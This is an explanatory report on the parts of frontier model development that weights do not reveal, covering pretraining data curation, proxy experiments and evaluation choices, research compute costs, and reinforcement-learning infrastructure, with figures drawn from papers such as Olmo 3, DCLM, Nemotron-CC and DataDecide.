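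A few open projects describe the whole process. One of them produced Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of web pages left after each step.

| Step | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Collect 104 Common Crawl snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| Remove spam, adult pages, junk and text not in English | 38.8 billion |
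| Remove exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Remove near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Cut passages that recur across pages | 9.7 billion |
| Choose pages for the final mixture | 3.15 billion |

About one page in 80 reached the final mixture.

### Extracting the text

A web page's code mixes the article with menus, advertisements and cookie notices. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of each page, but it keeps much of this clutter. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared three extraction methods by training 1.4-billion-weight models on the text they produced. On a scale where 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect, models trained on Common Crawl's own text scored 20.7. Text extracted from the page's code by two other programs gave scores of 24.1 and 24.5. The team chose the program behind the 24.1 score because it ran eight times as fast as the other.

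How much better extraction helps depends on later steps. *FLUX* (2026), which describes another web dataset, reports that better extraction gave a clear advantage at first, but that aggressive filtering removed much of it.

### Deciding which pages are good

The simplest filters are fixed rules. One rule, from an older dataset called C4, keeps only lines that end in punctuation. It improved test scores but threw away about 30% of the text. Penedo and colleagues looked for less wasteful rules while building FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens. They compared good and bad web text on more than 50 statistics, turned the clearest differences into 16 candidate rules, and trained models to test them. They kept three, which together removed 22% of the text and raised the overall score by about 1%.

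Classifiers have a bigger effect. A classifier is a small model that learns from examples of good and ordinary text, then scores every page for quality. The choice of examples matters a great deal. In a DCLM test with seven-billion-weight models, the models scored 35.7 when the examples of good text came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they were questions and answers written for training assistants, plus popular posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. Few people would have guessed this, and Li and colleagues found that human judgments of quality had only limited value for choosing pages.

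In the same test, keeping the best 10% of pages worked better than keeping the best 20%, which scored 38.7. But strict filters leave much less text, and different classifiers pick different pages. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) compared two classifiers on one web snapshot. Of the pages that at least one rated as high quality, both rated only 10% that highly. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset therefore combines three classifiers and uses each page's highest score.

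Filters also change which subjects a model learns about. FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, raised scores on the science test ARC from 46% to 57%. But it contains proportionally more about education and history than FineWeb, and less about business, entertainment and travel.

### Removing duplicates and test questions

Common Crawl revisits many pages, so its snapshots overlap. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-copies across all 96 snapshots they used, working backwards from the newest. This cut the dataset to 4 trillion tokens but barely improved the model trained on it.

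To find out why, they trained one model on the text they had kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text they had removed. The model trained on the removed text was better. The kept text had more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages, presumably because good pages tend to stay online, reappear in later snapshots and get removed as duplicates. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately worked better and left 20 trillion tokens.

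Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates across their whole collection and later added extra copies of the best pages. Someone who copied only the first step might repeat FineWeb's mistake.

Developers also try to remove the questions they will later use to test the model. Leaving them in may do the model little harm, but it makes the test scores unreliable. The Olmo team found complete test sets in some public datasets. Removing them substantially lowered scores on some tests, including the reading test DROP, but scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, went up. The first version of the team's detection tool missed one test set because of a processing error.

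### A comparison in which only the data changed

Su and colleagues trained models with eight billion weights on one trillion tokens each, using the same settings. All the models got the same code, papers, books, patents and Wikipedia articles, which made up 27% of their training text, and only the web text differed.

| Web text | Distinct tokens available | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
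| FineWeb-Edu | 0.2 trillion | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| DCLM | 1.0 trillion | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, all of it | 6.3 trillion | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 1.1 trillion | 59.0 | 60.1 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25. Better web text raised a model's score from 42.9 to 59.0 without longer training. But preparing that text took extra computing, because another language model wrote nearly half of the high-quality part.

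The exact margins may be unreliable, since NVIDIA built the winning dataset and did not remove test questions from it. But leaked questions probably don't explain the whole gap. When Li and colleagues removed suspected MMLU questions from the DCLM data, the MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7.

### Mixing sources and repeating the best ones

Olmo 3's main training mixture is 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% code and just under 3% maths pages, with small amounts of other text. Ettinger and colleagues used many tiny training runs to help choose these shares.

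They also tested extreme mixtures for a later training stage of 100 billion tokens. Leaving out maths, code and worked reasoning gave a maths score of 27.5. Adding more of these and leaving out question-and-answer data raised the maths score to 60.8, but lowered the score on multiple-choice questions outside science and maths from 78.1 to 69.6. The final mixture was a compromise, scoring 57.3 in maths and 77.4 on the multiple-choice questions.

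Good text is scarce, so a long run has to repeat it. If a subset has $U$ distinct tokens and makes up a share $s$ of a run of $D$ tokens, the run passes over the subset $r$ times:

$$r = \frac{sD}{U}$$

Take the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, with 1.1 trillion tokens and a 73% share of the training text. In a run of 15 trillion tokens,

$$r = \frac{0.73 \times 15}{1.1} \approx 10$$

Su and colleagues cite earlier research that found diminishing returns after about four passes over the same data. The dataset that won the one-trillion-token comparison could therefore be a poor choice for a long training run. The full dataset scored lower in that comparison, but a 15-trillion-token run would pass over it only 1.7 times.

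This also makes published percentages hard to reuse. Olmo 3's maths pages contain 34.1 billion distinct tokens and make up 2.56% of a 5.93-trillion-token mixture, so they appear about 4.5 times in the full mixture. A lab that copied the percentage into a 20-trillion-token run would repeat them 15 times, well above the limit of seven that the Olmo team set for its best web pages. To keep the repetition at 4.5, the lab would need more than three times as much maths text.

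### Rewriting text with another model

Developers can also get more good training text by having a language model rewrite existing pages. For Nemotron-CC, a 12-billion-weight model rewrote poor pages in the style of Wikipedia and turned good pages into summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers. In tests with eight-billion-weight models, rewriting the poor pages raised the average score from 52.5 to 54.0 but lowered the MMLU score by about a point. Replacing four of eight repetitions of the best pages with rewritten versions raised the average score from 55.8 to 56.7. Su and colleagues did not check whether the new text was accurate.

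Other teams got different results. In *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), a study of further training in Portuguese, rewriting good text raised a seven-billion-weight model's score by 3.4 points, while rewriting poor text raised it by only 0.5. When the Olmo team tried Nemotron-CC's rewritten text in its later training stage, the questions and answers helped, but the other kinds did worse than ordinary web pages. Developers who adopt someone else's rewriting method still have to test it in their own training mixture.

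### The order of the data

Many developers save their best text for the end of pretraining, when the learning rate falls. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training a 550-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens chosen for variety, then on 5 trillion chosen for quality. Web text made up about 49% of the first phase and 38% of the second.

A small amount of specialised data can have a large effect at this point. NVIDIA took a smaller model already trained on 14.9 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, including new legal datasets. These datasets raised its average LegalBench score from 64.6 to 74.7. Some of them closely follow the format of legal test questions, so part of the gain may come from practice with the format.

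Adding data too early can also cause problems. The Olmo team tried including example conversations before post-training, along with the special markers that separate speakers' turns. The model then produced these markers in its answers, which interfered with automatic scoring, and its GSM8K score fell from 49 to 0. When the team replaced the markers with ordinary text, the score was 46. The team decided to leave the markers out until post-training.

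### What the weights reveal about the data

A weight file does not record any of these choices. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, which take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the cleaned web pages that its developers chose from came to 36.5 terabytes. The file is far too small to hold a copy of them. It also contains no information about the pages that the filters rejected, because the model was not trained on them.

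Researchers can recover some information about fine-tuning data from a model's weights. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of each kind of text went into fine-tuning two small, older models, BERT and GPT-2. In the best cases, the estimated shares were off by an average of about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for GPT-2. The method compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't apply directly to pretraining, which starts from random numbers. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a way to use the weights to pick substitute fine-tuning data from public text. The substitutes sometimes worked almost as well as the original data, but the method did not reconstruct the original dataset or the code that made it.

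The weights are more useful for making new data. Penedo and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3 to score 460,000 pages as training examples for FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and the Olmo team used Qwen models to rewrite maths pages. Text rewritten by one model can even help to train a better one. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report that a model trained on rewritten text predicted several kinds of web text better than the rewriter did, with a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. Someone who obtains a strong model therefore gets a good tool for scoring and rewriting text, but still has to work out which text to give it and what instructions to use.

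### The experiments behind a recipe

Many of the failed experiments left out of model releases come from choosing data. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models while developing FineWeb, and Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments for DCLM. For Olmo 3's later training stage, Ettinger and colleagues tested 25 sources of maths data in 80 short runs and kept five.

Without these results, a newcomer may waste time on a plausible idea that others have already rejected. For example, DCLM reports that a model scored 26.1 when its training data was limited to the top 20% of pages by PageRank, which favors pages that many others link to, compared with 27.5 without this filter.

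Repeating small experiments like these is not very expensive. FineWeb's experiments took about 80,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $160,000 at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues use in their cost estimate. But Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that larger tests, which cost much more, could give more reliable guidance.

### Who publishes the data

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases. None came with the full data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source.

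NVIDIA's *Stage 0*, a guide to one of its pretraining recipes, estimates that the datasets NVIDIA has released cover 8 to 10 trillion of the mixture's 25 trillion tokens. That is 32% to 40%, although NVIDIA gives it as roughly 40% to 50%. The missing text includes code that makes up about 14% of the mixture, and NVIDIA advises users to supply their own.

A few projects release much more. The Olmo team released its data mixture, the larger pool from which it drew that mixture, and the processing code. The developers of *Apertus 1.5* list the exact version and licence of each of their public datasets. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion weights whose developers released the data mixtures and training code for every stage.

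Newcomers can build on this work without repeating all of it. The *OPEN-1B* team combined four public sources, relied on others' earlier filtering, and added only three simple filters. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a mixture that uses NVIDIA's quality ratings, repeats the best web text, and leaves out the medium-quality text.

### Data that money can buy

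Some developers can't publish all their data because they don't own the rights to all of it. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company promised to release only the data it has the right to redistribute.

A rival with enough money and lawyers can often buy similar material without much experience of training models. In February 2024, Reuters reported that Google had agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its content. AI companies also pay contractors to recruit programmers, doctors and other specialists, who write questions and example answers, mostly for post-training.

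Adding other sources to web text can make a model better or worse, depending on the web text. Li and colleagues added books, Wikipedia, academic papers, code and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange to several web datasets, so that these sources made up a third of the training text. This raised the model's score by 2.2 points with the loosely filtered C4 dataset but lowered it by 1.2 points with DCLM's own carefully filtered web text. A company that paid for such sources and added them in the same proportion could therefore end up with a worse model.

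## Deciding with small experiments and internal tests

A lab that has bought or filtered new data has to find out whether the data improves its model, but it can't afford to train the full-size model twice to compare the results. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip-hour, even the low end comes to about $173 million. Labs face the same problem with every new architecture, optimizer and setting.

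Labs therefore rely on proxy experiments, which are small, cheap training runs that help them decide how to do a large one. *Turning compute into intelligence*, an Air Street Press interview with an Anthropic researcher, describes how ideas that survive testing go to the people who decide on the big runs. Someone who downloads the finished model gets the result of those decisions, but needs their own experiments and tests to decide how to train the next model.

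### Why the winner can change with size

As training compute $C$ grows, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law:

$$L(C) = E + k\,C^{-\alpha}$$

$E$ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constant $k$ sets the size of the rest, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the rest shrinks as compute grows. Engineers train several small models, find the values of these three numbers that fit the results best, and extend the curve to the size they plan to train. They fit curves for reinforcement learning too.

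This example compares two methods using invented numbers. $C$ is in units of $10^{20}$ operations, and $E$ is 1.5 for both methods. Method A has $k = 1.2$ and $\alpha = 0.08$, and method B has $k = 1.1$ and $\alpha = 0.06$.

| Training compute (operations) | Loss with A | Loss with B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ | 2.700 | 2.600 | B |
| $10^{21}$ | 2.498 | 2.458 | B |
| $10^{22}$ | 2.330 | 2.334 | A, barely |
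| $10^{25}$ | 1.978 | 2.051 | A |

A team that stopped at $10^{21}$ operations would find B better in both tests. The only warning would be that B's lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04. The curves cross at about $8 \times 10^{21}$ operations, and a lab that chose B would need about 11 times as much compute to match A's loss at $10^{25}$.

Extending the curves can reveal this in advance, but only if the measurements are precise. Suppose the measured loss at $10^{21}$ operations is 0.02 too high for A and 0.02 too low for B. These errors are under 1%, but even if the team knew $E$ exactly, curves through the two smallest runs would predict a loss of 2.03 for A and 2.00 for B at $10^{25}$ operations, so the team would wrongly choose B.

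Some real methods behave like method A. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes innovations that help little or even do harm in small runs, but become more valuable as compute grows. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the transformer is an example because its advantage over the LSTM, an older architecture, increases with scale.

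This limits what outsiders can learn from small experiments. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined public training recipes and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. But the largest runs used $10^{19}$ operations, about a millionth of the compute for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining, so the 3.7 figure may leave out much of the benefit of methods that help only in large runs.

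A weight file gives its holder only one point on the curve of loss against compute. They can measure the finished model's loss, but not how the loss would have changed with more or less compute.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A comparison is only fair if each model has suitable settings, and the best settings change with size. The learning rate is the most important example. Each unit in a layer adds up $n$ inputs $x_i$, each multiplied by a weight. The Adam optimizer moves every weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, however large the gradient is. These moves tend to push the sum in the same direction, so one training step changes it by about

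$$\Delta y \approx \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i| \propto \eta\,n$$

If a layer becomes twice as wide, the same learning rate changes its output twice as much. To keep the change constant, engineers can divide the learning rate by the width:

$$\eta_{\text{large}} = \eta_{\text{small}} \times \frac{n_{\text{small}}}{n_{\text{large}}}$$

If 0.004 works best at a width of 256, this rule gives 0.000125 at a width of 8,192.

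Maximal update parametrization, or μP, combines this rule for the inner layers with matching rules for the starting weights and the output layer. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues used it to tune a model with 40 million weights and carried the settings over to one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model.

A newcomer can read these rules in the paper, but they mainly cover width. A lab that also changes the optimizer, batch size or training length has to check whether its settings still carry over.

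### How often small runs pick the better dataset

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how well small runs predict the results of larger ones. Existing models differ in data, optimizer and architecture all at once, so the team trained 1,050 new ones, using 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to one billion weights, and three random seeds. They planned to train every model on 100 tokens per weight, but most of the repeat runs at smaller sizes stopped early.

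Published formulas set the batch size and learning rate for each model size. The developers of the Olmo models had chosen the number and width of the layers by hand.

For each of the 300 possible pairs of the 25 datasets, Magnusson and colleagues checked whether the dataset that produced the better small model also produced the better billion-weight model, judged by the average score on ten multiple-choice tests. With small models of 150 million weights, it did in about 80% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Training each small model took about 2% of the compute needed for a billion-weight model.

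That still leaves about 60 wrong choices out of 300. Many of them probably do little harm, because the datasets that are hardest to tell apart are often those that produce equally good models.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of using scaling laws to extrapolate from several model sizes, and none chose datasets better than ranking them at one size with the same amount of compute. Ranking at one size can't predict a crossing like the one between methods A and B. The curves often seemed to cross, but it was hard to tell real crossings from chance. For some datasets, the scores of billion-weight models that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points.

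These results cover a fairly small jump in size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining used about 14,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs, and the best choice could change anywhere in between. Checking would mean training and comparing several frontier-size models. An established lab gets some of this evidence as a by-product of training its models, because it can compare each finished model with the lab's earlier forecast.

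### Which tests can support a decision

The choice of test matters as much as the size of the small model. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheap way to tell which tests are useful, drawing on 30 tests and hundreds of models. They defined signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is how much one model's score varies over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average:

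$$\text{signal} = \frac{m_{\max} - m_{\min}}{\bar m}, \qquad \text{noise} = \frac{\text{standard deviation over the last checkpoints}}{\bar m}$$

Suppose a group of models scores between 40 and 50, and each model's score varies by about half a point from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio of signal to noise is then about 20. If the models all scored between 40 and 42, the ratio would be about 4, and a lab could easily mistake a chance difference for a real one. The ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation between tests in how well their small-scale rankings held at larger scale, while neither signal nor noise alone was a good guide.

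Tests that small models nearly always fail have especially poor ratios. Heineman and colleagues got more out of such tests by measuring the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, in bits per byte:

$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{\log_2 p(\text{correct answer})}{\text{length of the answer in bytes}}$$

Suppose the correct answer is five bytes long and training on a better dataset raises the probability the model assigns to it from 1/1,024 to 1/32. The score improves from 2 bits per byte to 1. But if the model still assigns a higher probability to a wrong answer, its accuracy stays at zero.

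The table shows the ratio for billion-weight models and how often 150-million-weight models ranked pairs of datasets correctly.

| Test | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Correct choices, usual score | Correct choices, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
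| Minerva MATH (harder maths) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74% | 96% |
| Average score on all 30 tests | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77% | 84% |

On GSM8K, small models' usual scores were slightly worse than a coin toss at predicting which large model would do better. Bits per byte improved the predictions, but partly because Heineman and colleagues also used it to score the large models. A lab ultimately wants to know which large model will solve more problems. In *DataDecide*, the probability that small models gave to correct answers predicted larger models' ordinary scores about 80% of the time on two coding tests, but was little better than chance on two maths tests.

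Heineman and colleagues also found that testing on 16 of MMLU's subjects led to better decisions than testing on all of them. Earlier researchers had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 subjects, and ten of those subjects were also among the 20 with the worst ratios. Averaging each model's last few checkpoints raised the share of correct choices on the 30-test average from 68.9% to 71.3%.

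The models and results behind both studies are public, so a newcomer can start with tests that have a good record. They have to measure the ratio again for larger models, because a test that separates small models well may be too easy for large ones.

### Tests that only the lab has

OpenAI keeps a private test that measures a model's loss on a fixed part of the company's codebase, which it held out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports the results for 13 pretrained models, starting with GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

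Such a test can show progress in pretraining before the model can follow instructions or answer exam questions. Kaplan notes that researchers can also use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki (2026) writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing such figures took OpenAI some consideration because they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

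The measure has limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses because most of the progress between them came from post-training. The loss also depends on how text is split into tokens, and OpenAI's held-out set is small. A lab therefore needs other tests for finished models.

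Labs also need separate tests for half-trained models. They can measure the probability of each answer's text instead of having the model choose a letter, since an early checkpoint may have learned the answer but not yet the multiple-choice format. Heineman and colleagues found that smoothing a model's scores over time made it easier to predict from a partly finished run which model would end up ahead. This can help a lab stop weaker runs early.

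Private questions help keep test material out of the training data. Engineers can search the data for long runs of words that also appear in a test, but this misses paraphrases and translations. They can also test the model on new questions that are as difficult as the old ones. If it does much better on the old questions, it was probably trained on them or on something very similar.

A lab can mislead itself even if no questions leak. Suppose it tries 100 changes that all do nothing, and chance moves each model's score by about 2 points. The best of the 100 will still come out about 5 points above average. To guard against this, the lab can choose the winner with one set of questions and confirm the result with a separate set. If it keeps reusing the second set, that set gradually loses its value too.

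Public tests have this problem on a larger scale, because every developer can tune its models to them. They also become less useful as models approach the highest achievable score. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting the results.

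Anthropic combines its tests into a single index, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes about the research group. The index uses Epoch AI's method, which estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, but most of the hundreds of tests Anthropic includes are internal.

A thief could copy these test sets, and they would still be private enough to be useful. The original lab's old results would help less, because they show what a given score meant for that lab's models, with its data and tokenizer. The thief would have to score several of their own models to learn what the same score means for those.

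### What the experiments cost

Final training runs accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies.

The OpenAI figure is based on press reports that the company spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024. The reports also listed $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI's accounts spread over "multiple years." Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research and $5 billion in total. About $500 million of that total, or 10%, went to the final runs of released models. The share would be about 12% if the accounts spread the cost over one year and about 8% if they spread it over three, so final runs are a small part of the total in each case.

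Proxy experiments accounted for only part of the rest, which also paid for synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so their share of the computation is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

Epoch AI suggests that a company behind the frontier could skip many of these experiments by learning what worked for the leaders. If so, followers would spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, though its share drops to about 12% without its video models. Z.ai does not fit it. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

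A downloaded model does help with these design decisions. Its architecture settings show which design the developer chose, so the holder can copy the number of experts or the type of attention without repeating the comparison. But the settings don't show how much worse the rejected designs performed, or whether the same design would be best in a model ten times as large.

Experiments matter more if better methods, rather than larger runs, drive most progress. Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, but still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. These views are compatible because finding better methods takes a great many experiments. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than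 $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this relationship:

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

By this formula, a newcomer with the same researchers as a leading lab but a tenth of the research compute would progress about 35% as fast. The exponents are assumptions, so the exact figure means little. Still, a team that hires excellent researchers but can't run their experiments will lose much of the benefit of hiring them.

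### Is research taste tacit?

Researchers often use "taste" to mean good judgement about which experiments to run and which results to believe. There is some evidence that people learn it through practice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says employees start with tasks someone else has specified, later receive broader goals, and at the most senior levels decide which problems are worth working on. It adds that Claude, too, is weaker at choosing goals than at carrying out a well-specified experiment. But most companies give experienced staff more freedom, so the employees' progression doesn't show that the judgement is impossible to write down.

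Experiments have also corrected expert judgement. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws implying that developers should use most of any extra compute for larger models rather than more training text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at about the same rate, a simple rule that leading researchers had missed for two years. Their Chinchilla model, with 70 billion weights, outperformed DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-weight Gopher with roughly the same training compute.

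*DataDecide* is further evidence against the idea that choosing well always takes special insight, since a simple ranking rule got about 80% of the choices right. A lab could write down a good deal of its procedure for experiments:

- the sizes at which it tests every idea, and how settings change between them
- how many random seeds it uses, and how large a gain has to be before it counts
- which tests it trusts at each size
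- when a losing idea deserves a larger run because the gap is closing
- which questions it saves for the final check

Choosing what to test is harder to turn into a rule. Magnusson and colleagues could rank 25 datasets automatically, but people had to come up with the 25. Continuing to work on an idea that has lost in every small run so far also takes judgement. The Glasgow physicists persisted with sapphire because they had seen the Moscow results for themselves. An open-weight release can give a newcomer similar confidence when their first small versions of a design do badly, because it shows that the design works in a large model.

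A direct test of taste would give experienced researchers and newcomers the same small-run results and ask both groups to predict which method will perform best in a large run. If the experienced group did no better than the newcomers or a fitted curve, their advantage would have to come from something else, perhaps from thinking of better ideas. None of the studies above makes this comparison, so it is unclear how much of taste is tacit.

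### What the record of failed experiments adds

Some of what looks like taste may be memory of what has already failed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab has 100 ideas and five of them help. Its small test passes 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the useless ones. Four good ideas and 19 useless ones pass, so the lab needs 23 expensive larger runs to find four improvements.

Now suppose the lab can use another lab's records to rule out 50 of the useless ideas in advance. It runs 50 small tests instead of 100, and only four good ideas and nine useless ones pass. It then finds the same four improvements with 13 larger runs instead of 23, a saving that doesn't depend on tacit knowledge.

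*DataDecide* is a rare public record of this kind, because the release includes the models trained on the losing datasets as well as those trained on the winning ones. The pretraining took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips, or $1.6 million at $2 an hour. Anyone can try a new test on those models without retraining them.

Records of old failures can also mislead. A log of runs that stopped at $10^{21}$ operations would list method A as a failure. An entry is much more useful if it includes the model sizes, the settings, the number of seeds, and whether the gap was closing as the runs got larger.

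## Running reinforcement learning at frontier scale

Pretraining uses text that exists before the run starts, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its own training material during the run, often while using other programs. A lab therefore has to run the model, many small computers and a training job at the same time.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips. Beam, the first open-weight model from the US company Reflection, has 501 billion weights. The run produced more than 100 million rollouts (attempts at a task), or about 41 a second. Only 1,920 of the chips trained the model, while the other 8,576 ran it to generate rollouts. The hard part is connecting the rollout chips to the trainer and to a supply of good tasks.

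### One cycle

| Step | What happens | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw tasks | The system picks tasks and starts several attempts at each | Ordinary servers | Task collection and scheduler |
| Generate | The model writes text and calls tools | Most of the GPUs | A serving engine such as vLLM or SGLang |
| Run tools | Sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, carry out the model's commands | Processors, memory and storage | A disk image for each task, and a sandbox manager |
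| Score | Tests, rules or another model give each rollout a reward | Ordinary servers, plus GPUs for model graders | Graders |
| Train | The optimizer makes the better attempts more likely | A smaller group of GPUs | Much the same as for pretraining |
| Return the weights | The generators load the new version | A fast network | Transfer software |

In a common family of methods, the trainer compares attempts at the same task. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ in a group of $G$, the attempt's advantage is

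$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

Sandboxes can require a lot of equipment. *KLong* (2026), a study of very long tasks, describes a platform that runs more than 10,000 sandboxes at once from a library of over 25,000 disk images. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that one cluster of DeepSeek's platform manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes. Other parts of the system may therefore slow down a team that has plenty of GPUs. In the early system described in *K2-Horizon*, the bottleneck was often a few ordinary processes that tracked sessions, converted text to tokens and managed sandboxes.

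Sending the updated weights back to the generators is also a large job. Beam's weights take up a terabyte at two bytes each, and every copy of the generator needs the new version. The trainer and the generators may split the model across chips differently. Reflection sends the weights straight from the trainer's memory, without saving them to disk first, and each generator checks them before using them. For Kimi K2, Moonshot instead had the trainer and the generator take turns on the same chips.

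### Waiting for the slowest rollout

In the simplest design, the trainer waits until every rollout in a batch has finished. If each generator slot handles one rollout per batch, and the average rollout takes 10 minutes but the longest takes 40, the slots are busy only a quarter of the time. Delays like this are common when models use tools. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), which describes a model that operates desktop programs, reports that some rollouts took more than 40 minutes.

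Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, therefore tries to shorten the slowest rollouts instead of maximizing total tokens per second. The methods listed in *GLM-5* (2026) include using one-byte numbers in the generators, predicting several tokens ahead, and processing long inputs on separate chips so that processing one rollout's history doesn't interrupt the generation of another.

Restarting interrupted rollouts from the beginning is simple, but it teaches the model to write shorter answers, because long rollouts are more likely to be interrupted. If each rollout has a 1% chance of interruption per minute, a 10-minute rollout finishes undisturbed 90% of the time and a 60-minute one only 55% of the time. Short answers then become too common in the training data. DeepSeek saves every token as the model generates it, so an interrupted rollout can continue where it stopped.

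For tasks that involve tools, Z.ai and Reflection both use asynchronous training, in which the generators keep writing while the trainer updates the weights. The chips spend less time idle, but the data becomes stale. A rollout may start under one version of the weights and finish under another, and by the time the trainer sees it, the current model might have acted differently. Z.ai records the versions behind each rollout and discards it if

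$$w_{\text{now}} - w_{\text{oldest}} > \tau$$

where $w$ is the version number and $\tau$ is the largest gap allowed. *Safactory* (2026), which describes another training system, has a similar limit that users can set in a configuration file.

It takes experiments to find how many steps the trainer should be allowed to run ahead of the generators. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, got the best results with a limit of eight. They also compared two asynchronous designs. One sent new weights to the generators in the middle of rollouts, while the other generated a large batch and then trained on it in pieces. Both reached about the same final performance, but the first needed much less compute.

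Reflection had to keep adjusting its system during twelve production jobs. The trainer ran out of data when too few rollouts were in progress, and the data grew stale when there were too many. The right number changed with the mix of tasks. The company also found that the largest source of staleness was the difference in model versions between attempts at the same task, so shortening the queue in front of the trainer would have solved only part of the problem.

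### Why small differences in probability matter

Even when the weights are identical, the generator and the trainer give slightly different probabilities to the same text. They are usually separate programs whose kernels add numbers in different orders. The importance ratio measures the disagreement for each token:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}$$

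Here $x$ is the task, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and the two $\pi$s are the probabilities from the trainer and the generator. If the generator gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer gives it 0.49, the ratio is 0.98, which the trainer can use to give the token slightly less weight. When the data is stale, the ratio also includes the effect of the changed weights.

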